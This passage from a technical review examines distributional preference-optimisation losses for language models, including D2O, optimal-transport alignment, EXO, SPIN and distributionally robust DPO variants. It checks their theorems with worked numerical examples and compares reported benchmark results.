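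The loss also allows two reference policies. π_ref⁻ should be comparatively harmful, such as the model before any safety training, and π_ref⁺ should be comparatively good, such as the model from the last epoch. For efficiency, Duan and colleagues set both to the original Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in the main experiments. They used 11 anchors per prompt and chose α = β = 0.1 after searching over 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

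For example, three anchors with log-ratios of 4, 1 and −2 have an average log-ratio of 1. If the rejected response has a log-ratio of −9 and α = β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 and the loss is 0.31.

The gradient has the same structure as DPO's:

∇L_D2O = −E[ σ(−z) · ( (β / K) · Σ ∇ log π(y_i | x) − α · ∇ log π(y_l | x) ) ].

The K anchors for a prompt share one weight, σ(−z), and each gets 1/K of the push that DPO would give a single preferred response. Replacing a reference policy changes σ(−z), and therefore how hard training pushes on a prompt, but not which responses it pushes up or down.

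### Does the loss follow from distributional control?

Duan and colleagues connect their loss to GDC through their Lemma 1. They consider a policy that approximates the target p = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z under the constraint that p has a higher distributional reward than μ. They conclude that the reward takes the same form as in DPO, and that the reward of a distribution is its expected implicit reward. Both conclusions are correct up to an additive constant, but they follow from DPO's derivation and the averaging step above, without using GDC.

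Solving an actual GDC problem with this constraint would give a different answer. Among the distributions that satisfy the constraints, GDC selects the one closest to the reference policy. In the three-response example, the reference policy has an average reward of 0.7, which already exceeds A's reward of 0. The solution is therefore the reference policy itself, and no training is needed. Ordinary GDC uses a target average to determine λ, but "better than μ" doesn't specify one.

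The proof runs into a further difficulty. It starts from the objective

minimise over π: KL(p ‖ π) − [ r(p) − r(μ) ],

and handles the two parts one after the other. It first minimises the divergence, which gives π = p and lets the proof replace the reward with β · log(π / π_ref) plus a constant. It then maximises the reward gap over π. But p and μ are fixed, so the gap r(p) − r(μ) is just a number and the choice of π cannot affect it. The gap appears to depend on π only because of the substitution, which is valid only at π = p. Maximising it moves π away from p and so invalidates the substitution.

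In the example, the rewritten gap is 1.35 at π = p, which is correct. If A's probability falls to 0.001 while the odds between B and C stay the same, the rewritten gap rises to 7.0, although the true gap in average reward is only 1.64. The rewritten gap grows without limit as A's probability approaches zero.

Treating the two parts jointly would require replacing r(p) with the average true reward of π. The best policy would then give A, B and C probabilities of about 0.07, 0.17 and 0.76, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 under p. Neither version of the problem leads to the D2O loss. It is better to regard the loss as a proposal that extends DPO's implicit reward to averages, and to judge it on how it behaves. (The main text's formula for GDC also has a slip: it puts the *average* of each feature in the exponent instead of its value for the text in question. An average is the same for every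 text, so it would cancel and leave the original model unchanged.)

### Where the anchors come from

In the theory, the anchors' average log-ratio stands for an expectation over the policy being trained, but in practice most anchors are not sampled from that policy. Duan and colleagues wrote 11 moral instructions, such as requests to avoid harmful content or to make the answer suitable for children. Before training, they put each instruction before each of the 14,016 training questions and had the model answer, which produced 154,176 anchors. Training then used the questions without the instructions.

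The anchors are therefore answers to a different prompt from the one the policy trains on. The instructions also add human guidance about what a good answer looks like, even though nobody labels individual good answers. The paper acknowledges that the method relies on these instructions.

The method samples few new anchors during training. Sampling begins after 200 steps and then happens at intervals that grow as powers of two, each time replacing two of the anchors for a prompt. The single training epoch lasts 438 steps at a batch size of 32, so almost half of it uses only anchors generated in advance. Duan and colleagues explain that sampling more often would take too long. They describe the sampling distribution as a mixture of policies from different steps.

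It turns out that the anchors need to come from somewhere other than the current policy. For responses drawn from π itself, the average of ∇ log π is exactly zero, because probabilities sum to 1 and raising one means lowering others. D2O treats the anchors as fixed text when it computes the gradient. If they came from the current policy, their pushes would almost cancel on average and leave little more than the push against the rejected response. (A small effect remains because the anchors also influence the weight σ(−z), but it shrinks as K grows.)

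If the anchors come from another distribution ρ, such as the original model's answers under moral instructions, and there are many of them, their average contribution to the update is proportional to −∇ KL(ρ ‖ π). This moves the policy towards ρ, as supervised fine-tuning on those answers would. In practice, D2O therefore combines training against rejected responses with imitation of the model's own more careful answers. The weight σ(−z) scales both parts, so both weaken as the margin grows.

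### The claimed Jeffreys divergence

The published Theorem 1 has two parts. One is that D2O's preference model is an upper bound on DPO's. The other is that the loss implicitly contains a penalty on the Jeffreys divergence between the policy and the reference, provided that π_ref⁻ and π_ref⁺ are the same. The Jeffreys divergence adds the two directions of the KL divergence:

D_J(π, π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π).

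RLHF penalises KL(π ‖ π_ref), which becomes large when the policy often produces responses that are very unlikely under the reference. KL(π_ref ‖ π) becomes large when the policy stops producing responses that the reference produces often. Penalising both would help by also discouraging the policy from abandoning its earlier range of answers.

The argument for this claim derives the anchors' term from an objective with the usual penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). It then considers a second objective with the penalty α · KL(π_ref ‖ π), and states that the rejected response's term follows "similarly". But reversing the divergence changes the form of the solution. For a fixed reward, the best policy under the reversed penalty is

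π(y) = α · π_ref(y) / ( ν − r(y) ),

where ν is a number larger than every reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = ν − α · π_ref(y) / π(y), which contains no logarithm. This agrees approximately with α times the log-ratio plus a constant while the policy is close to the reference. For a response that has become a thousand times less likely than under the reference, the implied reward is 999α lower than for one whose probability has not changed, while the log-ratio puts the difference at only 6.9α. D2O tries to make rejected responses much less likely, which is where the approximation fails.

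The derivation also requires a single policy to be optimal under both penalties, and π* denotes both optima in the proof. But the optima differ in the three-response example with α = β = 1. The usual penalty gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, while the reversed penalty gives 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566. The proof also drops two additive constants from inside σ. These come from different objectives, so they need not cancel as DPO's log Z(x) terms do.

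We can check the claim more directly from the loss. If the anchors come from the current policy and both references are the same, the anchors' term in the margin is exactly +β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). A larger divergence increases the margin and lowers the loss, so this term rewards drift from the reference instead of penalising it. If the anchors come from the reference policy, the term becomes −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which does penalise drift, but only in that direction of the KL divergence.

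The two policies below show the difference when α = β = 1 and A is the only rejected response. Both give A the same probability, but one keeps the original odds between B and C, while the other almost never produces B.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Loss, anchors from the current policy | Loss, anchors from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.179, 0.493, 0.328 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.179, 0.001, 0.820 | 0.13 | 1.25 |

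With anchors from the current policy, the narrower policy has the lower loss, although no label favours C over B. With anchors from the reference policy, its loss is more than three times as high. The full Jeffreys penalty appears in neither case. The experiments are closer to the second case because the original model generated most of the anchors, but the moral instructions shift the distribution that the policy learns to imitate. The penalty also weakens as the margin grows, because σ(−z) multiplies its gradient.

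Duan and colleagues are inconsistent about what the two divergences would do. In the main text, they write that KL(π ‖ π_ref) encourages exploitation and KL(π_ref ‖ π) encourages exploration, but in the appendix they reverse the two.

### How the claims changed

In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Duan and colleagues' theorem had a third part, which stated that the D2O loss converges during training to a loss computed with both positive and negative samples. Their proof treats the anchors as a mixture in which a share γ are good responses and the rest come from μ. If A is the average log-ratio of the good responses and B that of the rejected ones, the two losses differ by at most (1 − γ) · |A − B|, ignoring α and β. This difference approaches zero as γ approaches 1, provided A − B stays bounded.

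The bound is correct, but the proof assumes that the share of good anchors approaches 1, which it needs to prove. Nothing in the loss keeps A − B bounded either, since training keeps pushing the two averages apart. The published version drops this part of the theorem.

In the first version, Duan and colleagues also called D2O "equivalent to" optimising a preference model over distributions, but in the published version they wrote only that it "can be considered as" doing so. They presented the Jeffreys divergence as a main result in the first abstract and replaced it with the upper bound on DPO in the published one. In the first introduction, they wrote that the Jeffreys term "better constrains the deviation from the original policy and encourages exploration". In the published introduction, they used the same words to describe the upper bound.

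## Other objectives called distributional

D2O's distribution is a set of responses to one prompt. In other methods called distributional, the word refers to the rewards across a whole dataset, the full range of responses to a prompt, the training data, or the people whose preferences the data record. The inventors of these methods also mean different things by stability.

### Distributions of rewards: alignment via optimal transport

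DPO compares implicit rewards pair by pair. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduces alignment via optimal transport (AOT), which compares whole collections of rewards instead. AOT collects the log-ratios of the preferred responses and, separately, those of the rejected responses, and trains the policy until the first collection dominates the second.

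The definition of dominance uses quantiles. For a collection of numbers U, the quantile Q_U(t) is the smallest value that at least a share t of the numbers do not exceed, so Q_U(0.5) is the median. U dominates V in the first order if

Q_U(t) ≥ Q_V(t) for every t between 0 and 1.

Suppose the preferred responses to three prompts have log-ratios of 1, 3 and 5, and the rejected responses to the same prompts have log-ratios of 2, 4 and 0. In ascending order, the rejected log-ratios are 0, 2 and 4, each lower than the preferred log-ratio of the same rank, so the preferred responses dominate. Yet the rejected response has the higher log-ratio on the first two prompts.

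Dominance is therefore a weaker condition than the one behind DPO, because it holds whenever every preferred response beats its own rejected response. Melnyk and colleagues write that pairwise methods do not produce a preference at the level of distributions, but this can be true only when training leaves some pairs in the wrong order.

To turn dominance into a loss, AOT applies a convex function h to the gap at each quantile and averages the results. The version that scored best uses DPO's own function:

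L_AOT = average over i of −log σ( β · (u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎) ),

where u₍ᵢ₎ and v₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values in the two collections. In the example every sorted gap is 1, so at β = 1 the AOT loss is 0.31. DPO's loss on the same three pairs is 0.88.

The name comes from optimal transport, the problem of matching two distributions to minimise a total, here the sum of h(u − v) over matched pairs. When u and v are single numbers and h is convex, sorting both sets and matching them in order solves this problem. If u₁ ≤ u₂ and v₁ ≤ v₂, matching in order gives the differences u₁ − v₁ and u₂ − v₂, while crossing gives u₁ − v₂ and u₂ − v₁. Both pairs of differences have the same sum, but the crossed ones lie further apart, so a convex h gives them a total at least as large. For the numbers 1 and 3 against 0 and 2, the total is 0.63 in order and 1.36 crossed. Uncrossing such pairs one at a time eventually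 leads to the sorted order, which therefore has the lowest total. In training, AOT sorts each batch, holds the matching fixed and computes the gradient as usual.

Sorting changes only the weights in that gradient. Training still pushes every preferred response up and every rejected one down. In the example, DPO's weights are 0.73 for each of the two wrongly ordered pairs and 0.007 for the third, whereas AOT gives every response a weight of 0.27 because sorting discards the information about which pairs are in the wrong order. AOT's weights never reach zero, so it keeps widening the gaps after dominance holds, as DPO does with its margins.

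The example uses the *unpaired* form of AOT, which also works when the preferred and rejected responses answer different prompts. However, the log Z(x) term cancels only between responses to the same prompt, and unpaired AOT compares log-ratios across prompts as if log Z(x) were the same for every prompt.

The *paired* form computes log[π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)] for each pair under both the trained and reference policies, and requires the collection of values from the trained policy to dominate the collection from the reference policy. Without sorting, the difference between the two values for each pair would be z/β and the loss would be DPO's. The two losses differ only if training has changed the ranking of the pairs.

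Melnyk and colleagues trained several models of seven or eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset with more than 60,000 preference pairs. They used a language model to compare the trained models' answers to 805 AlpacaEval questions with reference answers. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

| Starting model | Judge | Before | DPO | IPO | Paired AOT | Unpaired AOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
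| Merlinite-7B | GPT-4 | 17.1 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| Merlinite-7B | Llama-3-70B | 28.8 | 36.8 | 43.1 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B | 5.6 | 17.9 | 15.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | Llama-3-70B | 14.3 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B | 25.4 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B | 25.6 | 28.8 | 28.4 | 32.8 | 34.3 |

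Both forms of AOT beat DPO in every row, but the lead varies with the judge and the model. For Merlinite-7B, paired AOT leads DPO by 7.5 points with Llama-3-70B as the judge but by only 2.5 with GPT-4. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it leads by half a point. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the methods mostly score within a point or two of each other.

The claim about stability rests on four training runs per method, all starting from Merlinite-7B and scored with the Llama judge. The standard deviation of the win rate was 0.35 points for unpaired AOT, 1.48 for paired AOT, 1.56 for IPO and 2.35 for DPO. With so few runs, the difference between 1.48 and 2.35 could easily be chance, while the difference between 0.35 and 2.35 is less likely to be. These standard deviations measure how repeatable the final score is, not gradient noise, convergence speed or collapse.

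AOT's gradient is also biased when the batch is small, because the sorted matching depends on which examples share a batch. DPO's gradient is unbiased at any batch size. Melnyk and colleagues prove that AOT's bias disappears as the batch grows, provided the log-ratios are bounded. A separate theorem bounds how fast violations of dominance shrink with more data. In their experiments, AOT's win rate rose with the batch size, which memory limited to 35 examples per processor.

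### Distributions of responses: matching a target policy

The RLHF objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal policy, so maximising it means fitting π to the target distribution π*. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, base their training method, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), on this fact. They argue that DPO fits the same target but minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(π* ‖ π).

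Both divergences are zero only when π equals π*, so the direction affects the final policy only if the network cannot reproduce the target. Suppose the target gives three responses probabilities of 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495, and the network can produce only the two policies below.

| Policy | KL(π ‖ π*) | KL(π* ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

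The two directions of the KL divergence penalise different mistakes most heavily, as with the two halves of the Jeffreys divergence. The even policy gives the middle response a third of the probability, although the target almost never produces it. This adds 1.17 to KL(π ‖ π*) but hardly affects KL(π* ‖ π). The first policy gives the third response too little probability, which KL(π* ‖ π) penalises heavily.

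Ji and colleagues call the first direction mode-seeking and the second mean-seeking. They prefer the first because a deployed model samples answers from its own distribution, so any probability it places on bad answers makes it likelier to produce them. However, a mode-seeking policy can lose variety by no longer producing some kinds of good answer.

EXO estimates the divergence from K responses sampled from the reference policy. It converts their log-ratios and their rewards into two probability distributions over the K samples,

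p(i) ∝ exp( β₁ · log[ π(y_i | x) / π_ref(y_i | x) ] ) and q(i) ∝ exp( r(x, y_i) / β₂ ), with β₁β₂ = β,

and minimises KL(p ‖ q). Normalising over the samples avoids the partition function. It also means that adding the same number to all K log-ratios changes nothing, so EXO is as indifferent as DPO to the absolute probabilities of the responses.

With two responses and β₂ = 1, the comparison with DPO is simple. The policy's distribution is σ(z) and 1 − σ(z), and the rewards imply some preference probability p. DPO trained on labels with that probability pushes the margin with a force of p − σ(z). EXO's force is

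σ(z) · σ(−z) · ( log[ p / (1 − p) ] − z ).

The DPO and EXO gradients are both zero at the same margin, which is 2 for p = 0.88. At a margin of 0, EXO's gradient is larger than DPO's (0.50 against 0.38). At a margin of −4, which strongly favours the rejected response, DPO's gradient is 0.86 and EXO's is only 0.11. The direction of the divergence therefore affects how quickly training corrects an error, even when both losses have the same optimum.

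DPO on pairwise data is only approximately equivalent to minimising KL(π* ‖ π). In the earlier example with three responses and a network that could not change the odds between A and B, the RLHF optimum gave C a probability of 0.56, and DPO on all three pairs gave it 0.51. Minimising KL(π* ‖ π) with the same rewards would give 0.53, so the differences are small in this case.

Ji and colleagues argue that EXO is more stable than reinforcement learning (RL) because it avoids RL's noisy gradients. They prove that EXO improves the policy in the same direction as RL when the number of samples is large. The stability argument supports replacing PPO, but it doesn't favour EXO over DPO, which has the same advantage. Their case against DPO concerns the policy that training produces.

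Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) uses the human answers in a supervised dataset as its target. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a training toolkit, describes the procedure. The current reference policy answers every prompt in the dataset, and each generated answer is paired with the human answer to the same prompt. Training minimises DPO's loss on these pairs, with the human answer as the preferred response and the generated answer as the rejected one. After each round, the trained policy becomes the new reference and generates new rejected answers.

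The loss is still instance-level, and only the target is a distribution. At the start of a round, the rejected responses come from the policy itself, so their average contribution to the gradient is zero, for the same reason that anchors from the current policy would cancel in D2O. The first step of every round is therefore, on average, a step of supervised fine-tuning, which reduces the divergence from the human answers to the policy. If the policy matched the distribution of human answers, preferred and rejected responses would have the same distribution and the average gradient would be zero. D2O instead uses the model's own text as the preferred side of each pair.

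*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) reports that the first round of SPIN, trained on 50,000 generated answers, performed about as well as DPO trained on 62,000 new preference pairs, and that the second round surpassed DPO on most of the test datasets. SPIN has the practical advantage of needing no new preference labels. But the two methods learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training procedure, and benchmark scores do not measure how noisy or fast the training was.

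### Distributions of data: robust DPO

DPO minimises the average loss over the observed pairs. Distributionally robust versions minimise the worst average loss over all data distributions within some distance ρ of the observed one:

minimise over π: max over P of E_P[ loss ], with distance(P, observed data) ≤ ρ.

The observed distribution is one of the candidates, so this worst-case loss is never below DPO's loss. The aim is a policy that still performs well when users' preferences differ from the annotators'.

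*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops two versions. KLDPO measures distance by the KL divergence, so the worst case keeps the observed pairs but changes how often each occurs. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another, so the worst case can also alter the examples slightly. Solving either problem exactly is impractical for a language model, so Xu and colleagues approximate WDPO by adding a penalty on how sharply the loss responds to small changes in the data, and KLDPO by weighting each pair in proportion to exp(loss / τ).

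Three pairs with margins of 1, 0 and −2 have losses of 0.31, 0.69 and 2.13, and at τ = 1 their weights are 0.12, 0.17 and 0.71. The experiments on the largest models used τ values of 0.005 and 0.01. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight, so a few pairs can dominate a training step. This should make the gradient noisier than DPO's unless the implementation rescales the losses.

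Xu and colleagues use "stable performance" in a different sense. They trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text, then evaluated it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO's score fell as the preferences shifted, while the robust versions' scores held up. In a larger test, they generated ten responses per prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Llama models on these pairs. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.55 after DPO, 0.62 after WDPO and 0.74 after KLDPO. KLDPO also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.62 to as much as 0.75. On a test of multi-step reasoning, however, the larger model's score fell from 0.44 after DPO to 0.36 or less.

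For a simplified class of policies, the proven upper bound on the error in the parameters shrinks with the number of examples n as n^(−1/4) for both robust versions and as n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times the data for the robust versions and four times for DPO, so the theory does not support faster convergence for the robust versions. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof would close the gap.

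Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a worst case over all the data includes prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. Their method, DPO-PRO, keeps the prompts and responses fixed and varies only the preference probability. If an estimated share q of people prefer y₁, the worst case moves this share by up to √(ρ · q(1 − q)) away from the response the policy currently favours. This formula gives the worst case directly, so no inner search is needed. The resulting loss is DPO's plus a penalty that is proportional to the size of the margin and heaviest when people are nearly evenly divided.

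For q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, the worst-case share is 0.67, which lowers the best margin from 1.39 to 0.72. For q = 0.6, the worst case crosses one half, and the best margin is zero. For q = 1, the formula makes no adjustment. Unless the practitioner softens the labels first, DPO-PRO is therefore identical to DPO on a dataset with one label per pair, and margins can still grow without limit.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small model, on UltraFeedback with preference probabilities from a reward model. They reversed those preferences with a probability of 0, 0.3 or 0.6. The table shows win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Dr.DPO is an earlier variant designed to be robust to noisy data.

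| Method | No reversals | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.77 | 36.19 | 26.97 |
| Dr.DPO | 44.85 | 38.84 | 25.51 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.24 | 35.17 | 28.75 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.33 | 33.54 | 27.97 |

DPO-PRO leads only in the last column. Kim and colleagues write that it wins at every noise level when a reward model judges the responses, but in their own results at a noise level of 0.3, its best win rate was 27.76%, below 28.23% for DPO and 29.14% for Dr.DPO.

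In the last column, the reversal probability is 0.6, so the labels favour the worse response more often than the better one, and every preference probability falls between 0.4 and 0.6. At ρ = 0.1 the worst case can move each of them past one half, so the best margin is zero on every pair and the ideal outcome is not to train at all. That setting achieved the highest reward-model win rate in the column, 24.06% against 21.77% for DPO. Ignoring labels that are mostly wrong is sensible, but it is a limited kind of robustness.

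In a second task, models wrote reward functions for a public health programme. Without label noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. When labels were reversed with probability 0.3, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Corrupting the labels should not improve a method by almost 29 points, so these win rates are probably too imprecise to rank the methods.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, protect against three kinds of change at once. Their method gives more weight to groups of examples with high losses, perturbs the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss, and allows for a share ρ of reversed labels. The label part has a simple form:

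−log σ(z) + ρ · max(z, 0).

For positive margins, this loss equals the average DPO loss when a share ρ of the labels are flipped. The margin that minimises it is log[(1 − ρ)/ρ], or 4.6 for ρ = 0.01 and 2.9 for ρ = 0.05. Unlike DPO-PRO, TPO gives a finite target margin even when each pair has a single label. Jian and Yang claim this reduces overconfidence. A finite target removes one cause of unbounded growth in the margin, though the loss still depends on the two responses only through z.

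Accuracy was the share of test pairs in which a model ordered the two responses correctly. With all three kinds of change present, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 82.60% after DPO, 84.21% after WDPO and 85.25% after TPO. In the group with the lowest accuracy, DPO scored 76.40% and TPO 79.94%. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, however, WDPO scored lower than DPO, at 86.71% compared with 87.44%.

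Jian and Yang's DPO baseline also casts doubt on the gains from KLDPO. They used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as Xu and colleagues, and the same reward model to choose training pairs. Their plain DPO model scored 75.4% on IFEval, about the same as Xu and colleagues' best KLDPO run. On difficult mathematics problems, their DPO model scored 19.5%, while Xu and colleagues' scored 3%. The two teams used different training data and schedules, and may have scored the tests differently. Still, the training recipe seems to matter about as much as the choice between a robust and an ordinary loss. TPO's best IFEval score was 79.6%, 4.2 points above Jian and Yang's stronger DPO baseline.

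### Distributions of annotators: keeping minority preferences

Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to train a policy whose answers reflect the spread of opinion within a group. A robust loss, by contrast, treats one ordering of the responses as correct even when it accounts for disagreement.

DPO does not reproduce the split in people's preferences, even with perfect data. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer another, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. DPO's optimum has a margin of 0.85. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds between the answers by about 4,800, so the policy almost never gives the minority's answer. The policy would give the two answers 70% and 30% only at β = 1. RLHF has the same optimum, so the minority view is lost because both methods maximise reward with a small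 penalty.

GDPO models people's beliefs, the opinions that explain why they prefer different answers. One part of its objective trains the model to express each belief as often as the group holds it. The other part applies preference training separately for each belief, so that people who disagree no longer create conflicting training signals for the same comparison. Yao and colleagues tested it on synthetic opinions and film reviews, and reported that it moved the model closer to the group's distribution of beliefs, while DPO failed to match that distribution. The method needs data on who believes what, which ordinary preference pairs do not contain.

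## Which loss bounds which

D2O, AOT and the robust methods all pass DPO's implicit rewards through the same function, −log σ. Although they differ in what they average, sort or reweight, we can compare their losses directly for a fixed policy and a fixed set of responses. Duan and colleagues claim an inequality of this kind for D2O. It is false as stated, but a closely related inequality is true and shows that D2O's loss is below DPO's.

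### What Theorem 1 states

Take one prompt. Draw a response y from the policy π and, independently, a rejected response y′ from μ. Let z be DPO's margin with y as the preferred response and y′ as the rejected one, and let m be the average of z over all such draws. The part of Theorem 1 that concerns DPO then reads

σ(m) ≥ average of σ(z), when α = β.

The left side is the probability of preferring π to μ under the distribution-level Bradley-Terry model. The right side is DPO's instance-level preference probability, averaged over pairs.

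The theorem compares probabilities, whereas training minimises losses. The theorem also pairs every policy response with every rejected response, and omits the human-preferred responses on which DPO normally trains.

### The proof

The proof takes two lines. Equation 14 in the paper starts from the distribution-level probability. It rewrites the difference of two averages as the average of a difference, which is always allowed, and then moves the average from inside σ to outside it:

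σ( average of z ) ≥ average of σ(z).

Equation 15 sets α = β and uses a single reference policy, so the expression inside σ becomes DPO's margin. These conditions are needed only to match DPO, and the inequality in equation 14 holds without them.

That inequality is Jensen's inequality for a concave function, but σ is concave only for positive margins. Its second derivative is

σ(z) · σ(−z) · ( 1 − 2σ(z) ),

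which is negative when z is above zero and positive when z is below zero. On the negative side the curve bends upwards and Jensen's inequality runs the other way.

The distribution-level probability can be lower than the instance-level average, so the claimed upper bound does not always hold. If the margin is equally likely to be −6 or 2, its average is −2 and the distribution-level probability is σ(−2) = 0.119. The instance-level probabilities are σ(−6) = 0.002 and σ(2) = 0.881, which average 0.442.

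Even an optimal policy can produce such margins. The average log-ratio of a policy's own responses is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, but the rejected response can have a log-ratio higher than that average. Take the optimal policy from the earlier example, in which responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If A is the rejected response, the margins are 0, 1 and 2, and the theorem holds, with 0.79 on the left side and 0.77 on the right. If a wrong label makes C the rejected response, the margins are −2, −1 and 0, and the theorem fails, with 0.343 on the left side and 0.364 on the right.

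A sufficient condition is that no margin is negative. For two equally likely margins, m + s and m − s, there is an exact answer, because

σ(m + s) + σ(m − s) = 1 + sinh(m) / ( cosh(m) + cosh(s) ).

As s grows, the fraction approaches zero and the average probability approaches one half. The average therefore falls below σ(m) when m is positive, as the theorem requires, and rises above σ(m) when m is negative.

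For other distributions, a positive average margin is not enough. Margins of 4, 4, 4 and −9 average 0.75, which gives 0.68 on the left, but the average probability is 0.74, so the inequality fails. D2O's training pushes the average margin up, so the inequality probably holds for many prompts later in training, but this depends on the data and the policy and is not guaranteed.

### Taking the logarithm repairs the claim

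The D2O loss contains log σ rather than σ. Because −log σ is convex, log σ is concave everywhere, and Jensen's inequality applies without any condition on the signs of the margins:

log σ(m) ≥ average of log σ(z).

Changing the sign of both sides turns this into a statement about losses:

−log σ(m) ≤ average of −log σ(z).

The left side is D2O's loss for the prompt, and the right side is the DPO loss averaged over pairs of the same responses. The inequality holds for any number of anchors and still holds after averaging over prompts. It also holds when α and β differ or when there are two reference policies, provided both losses use the same coefficients and reference policies, although the right side is then no longer exactly DPO's loss. For the counterexample's margins of −6 and 2, D2O's loss is 2.13 and the pair-averaged loss is 3.06, so the repaired inequality holds.

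Even if Theorem 1 were correct, it would imply this result only indirectly, because its right side averages the probabilities, while DPO averages their logarithms. The logarithm is concave, so −log of the average probability is never above DPO's average loss. In the example, these values are 0.82 and 3.06. D2O's loss lies below both values where Theorem 1 holds and between them where it fails, as in the example, where it is 2.13.

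The loss is a negative log-probability, so an upper bound on the log-probability gives a lower bound on the loss. The paper by Duan and colleagues is confusing in places because it switches between the two. The abstract describes D2O's preference model as an upper bound of DPO. The appendix correctly describes the pair-averaged loss as an upper bound of the D2O loss, which is equivalent after the change of sign. The main text calls DPO on D2O's data the "lower bound" of D2O, which is true only for log-probabilities, not for losses.

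The inequality between the D2O and DPO losses is guaranteed only when both are computed on the same responses. D2O uses anchors in place of the human-preferred responses, so the inequality applies to DPO with anchors as the preferred responses. It implies nothing about ordinary DPO on human-labelled pairs, because D2O's loss does not include the log-ratios of the human-preferred responses. A policy can change those log-ratios, and therefore DPO's loss, without changing D2O's loss.

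### How far apart the two losses can be

Duan and colleagues give no limit on the Jensen gap between the pair-averaged loss and their own, but the general limit of one eighth of the variance applies to it. To prove that limit, write ℓ(z) for −log σ(z). Its second derivative is σ(z) · σ(−z), the product of two positive numbers that sum to 1, so it is at most one quarter. Taylor's theorem then gives

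ℓ(z) ≤ ℓ(m) + ℓ′(m) · (z − m) + (z − m)² / 8.

Averaging over the pairs removes the middle term, because z − m averages to zero, and leaves

average of ℓ(z) − ℓ(m) ≤ variance of z / 8.

Margins of −6 and 2 have a variance of 16, so the gap cannot exceed 2. It is actually 0.94.

A different bound is tighter when the margins are widely spread. The slope of ℓ lies between −1 and 0, so the slope of ℓ(z) + z/2 lies between −1/2 and 1/2. That function can therefore change by at most half the distance between z and m, so the gap is at most half the average of |z − m|. For margins of −20 and 20, the actual gap is 9.31, while this bound is 10 and the variance bound is 50.

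In D2O, all the anchors for a prompt are compared with the same rejected response, so their margins differ only by β times the difference in their log-ratios. At β = 0.1, the variance limit on the gap between D2O's loss and the pair-averaged loss is therefore the variance of the log-ratios divided by 800. In the earlier example, the anchors have log-ratios of 4, 1 and −2, and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −9. D2O's loss is 0.313 and the pair-averaged loss is 0.319, a gap of only 0.006. The gap can reach 0.5 at this β only if the anchors' log-ratios have a standard deviation of at least 20.

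Large spreads are possible because a log-ratio is a sum over hundreds of tokens. D2O's loss doesn't prevent them, since it depends on the anchors only through their average. Anchors with log-ratios of 30, 0 and −27 also average 1 and give a D2O loss of 0.313, but the pair-averaged loss is now 0.77. A small D2O loss implies a small pair-averaged loss only if the spread among the anchors is also small, which one has to measure separately.

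### Five losses on one example

The remaining losses can also be ordered. Suppose one prompt has two preferred responses with implicit rewards of −4 and 3, and two rejected responses with implicit rewards of 2 and 1. The observed pairs are −4 against 2 and 3 against 1, so the margins are again −6 and 2.

| Loss | What enters −log σ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged rewards, as in D2O | The average preferred reward minus the average rejected one: −2 | 2.13 |
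| Sorted rewards, as in unpaired AOT | Rewards matched by rank: −5 and 1 | 2.66 |
| DPO | The observed pairs: −6 and 2 | 3.06 |
| Binary classification | Each reward separately: −4 and 3 for the preferred, −2 and −1 for the rejected | 3.75 |
| Worst case, KL penalty of weight 1 | The observed pairs, with most weight on the worse one | 5.31 |

(The table uses D2O's general form, which the proof in the paper also covers and which allows several rejected responses per prompt.)

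Jensen's inequality also relates the loss on averaged rewards to the loss on sorted rewards. Any one-to-one matching of the responses produces margins with the same average, here −2, because each reward appears exactly once. The average loss over those margins is therefore at least the loss at −2.

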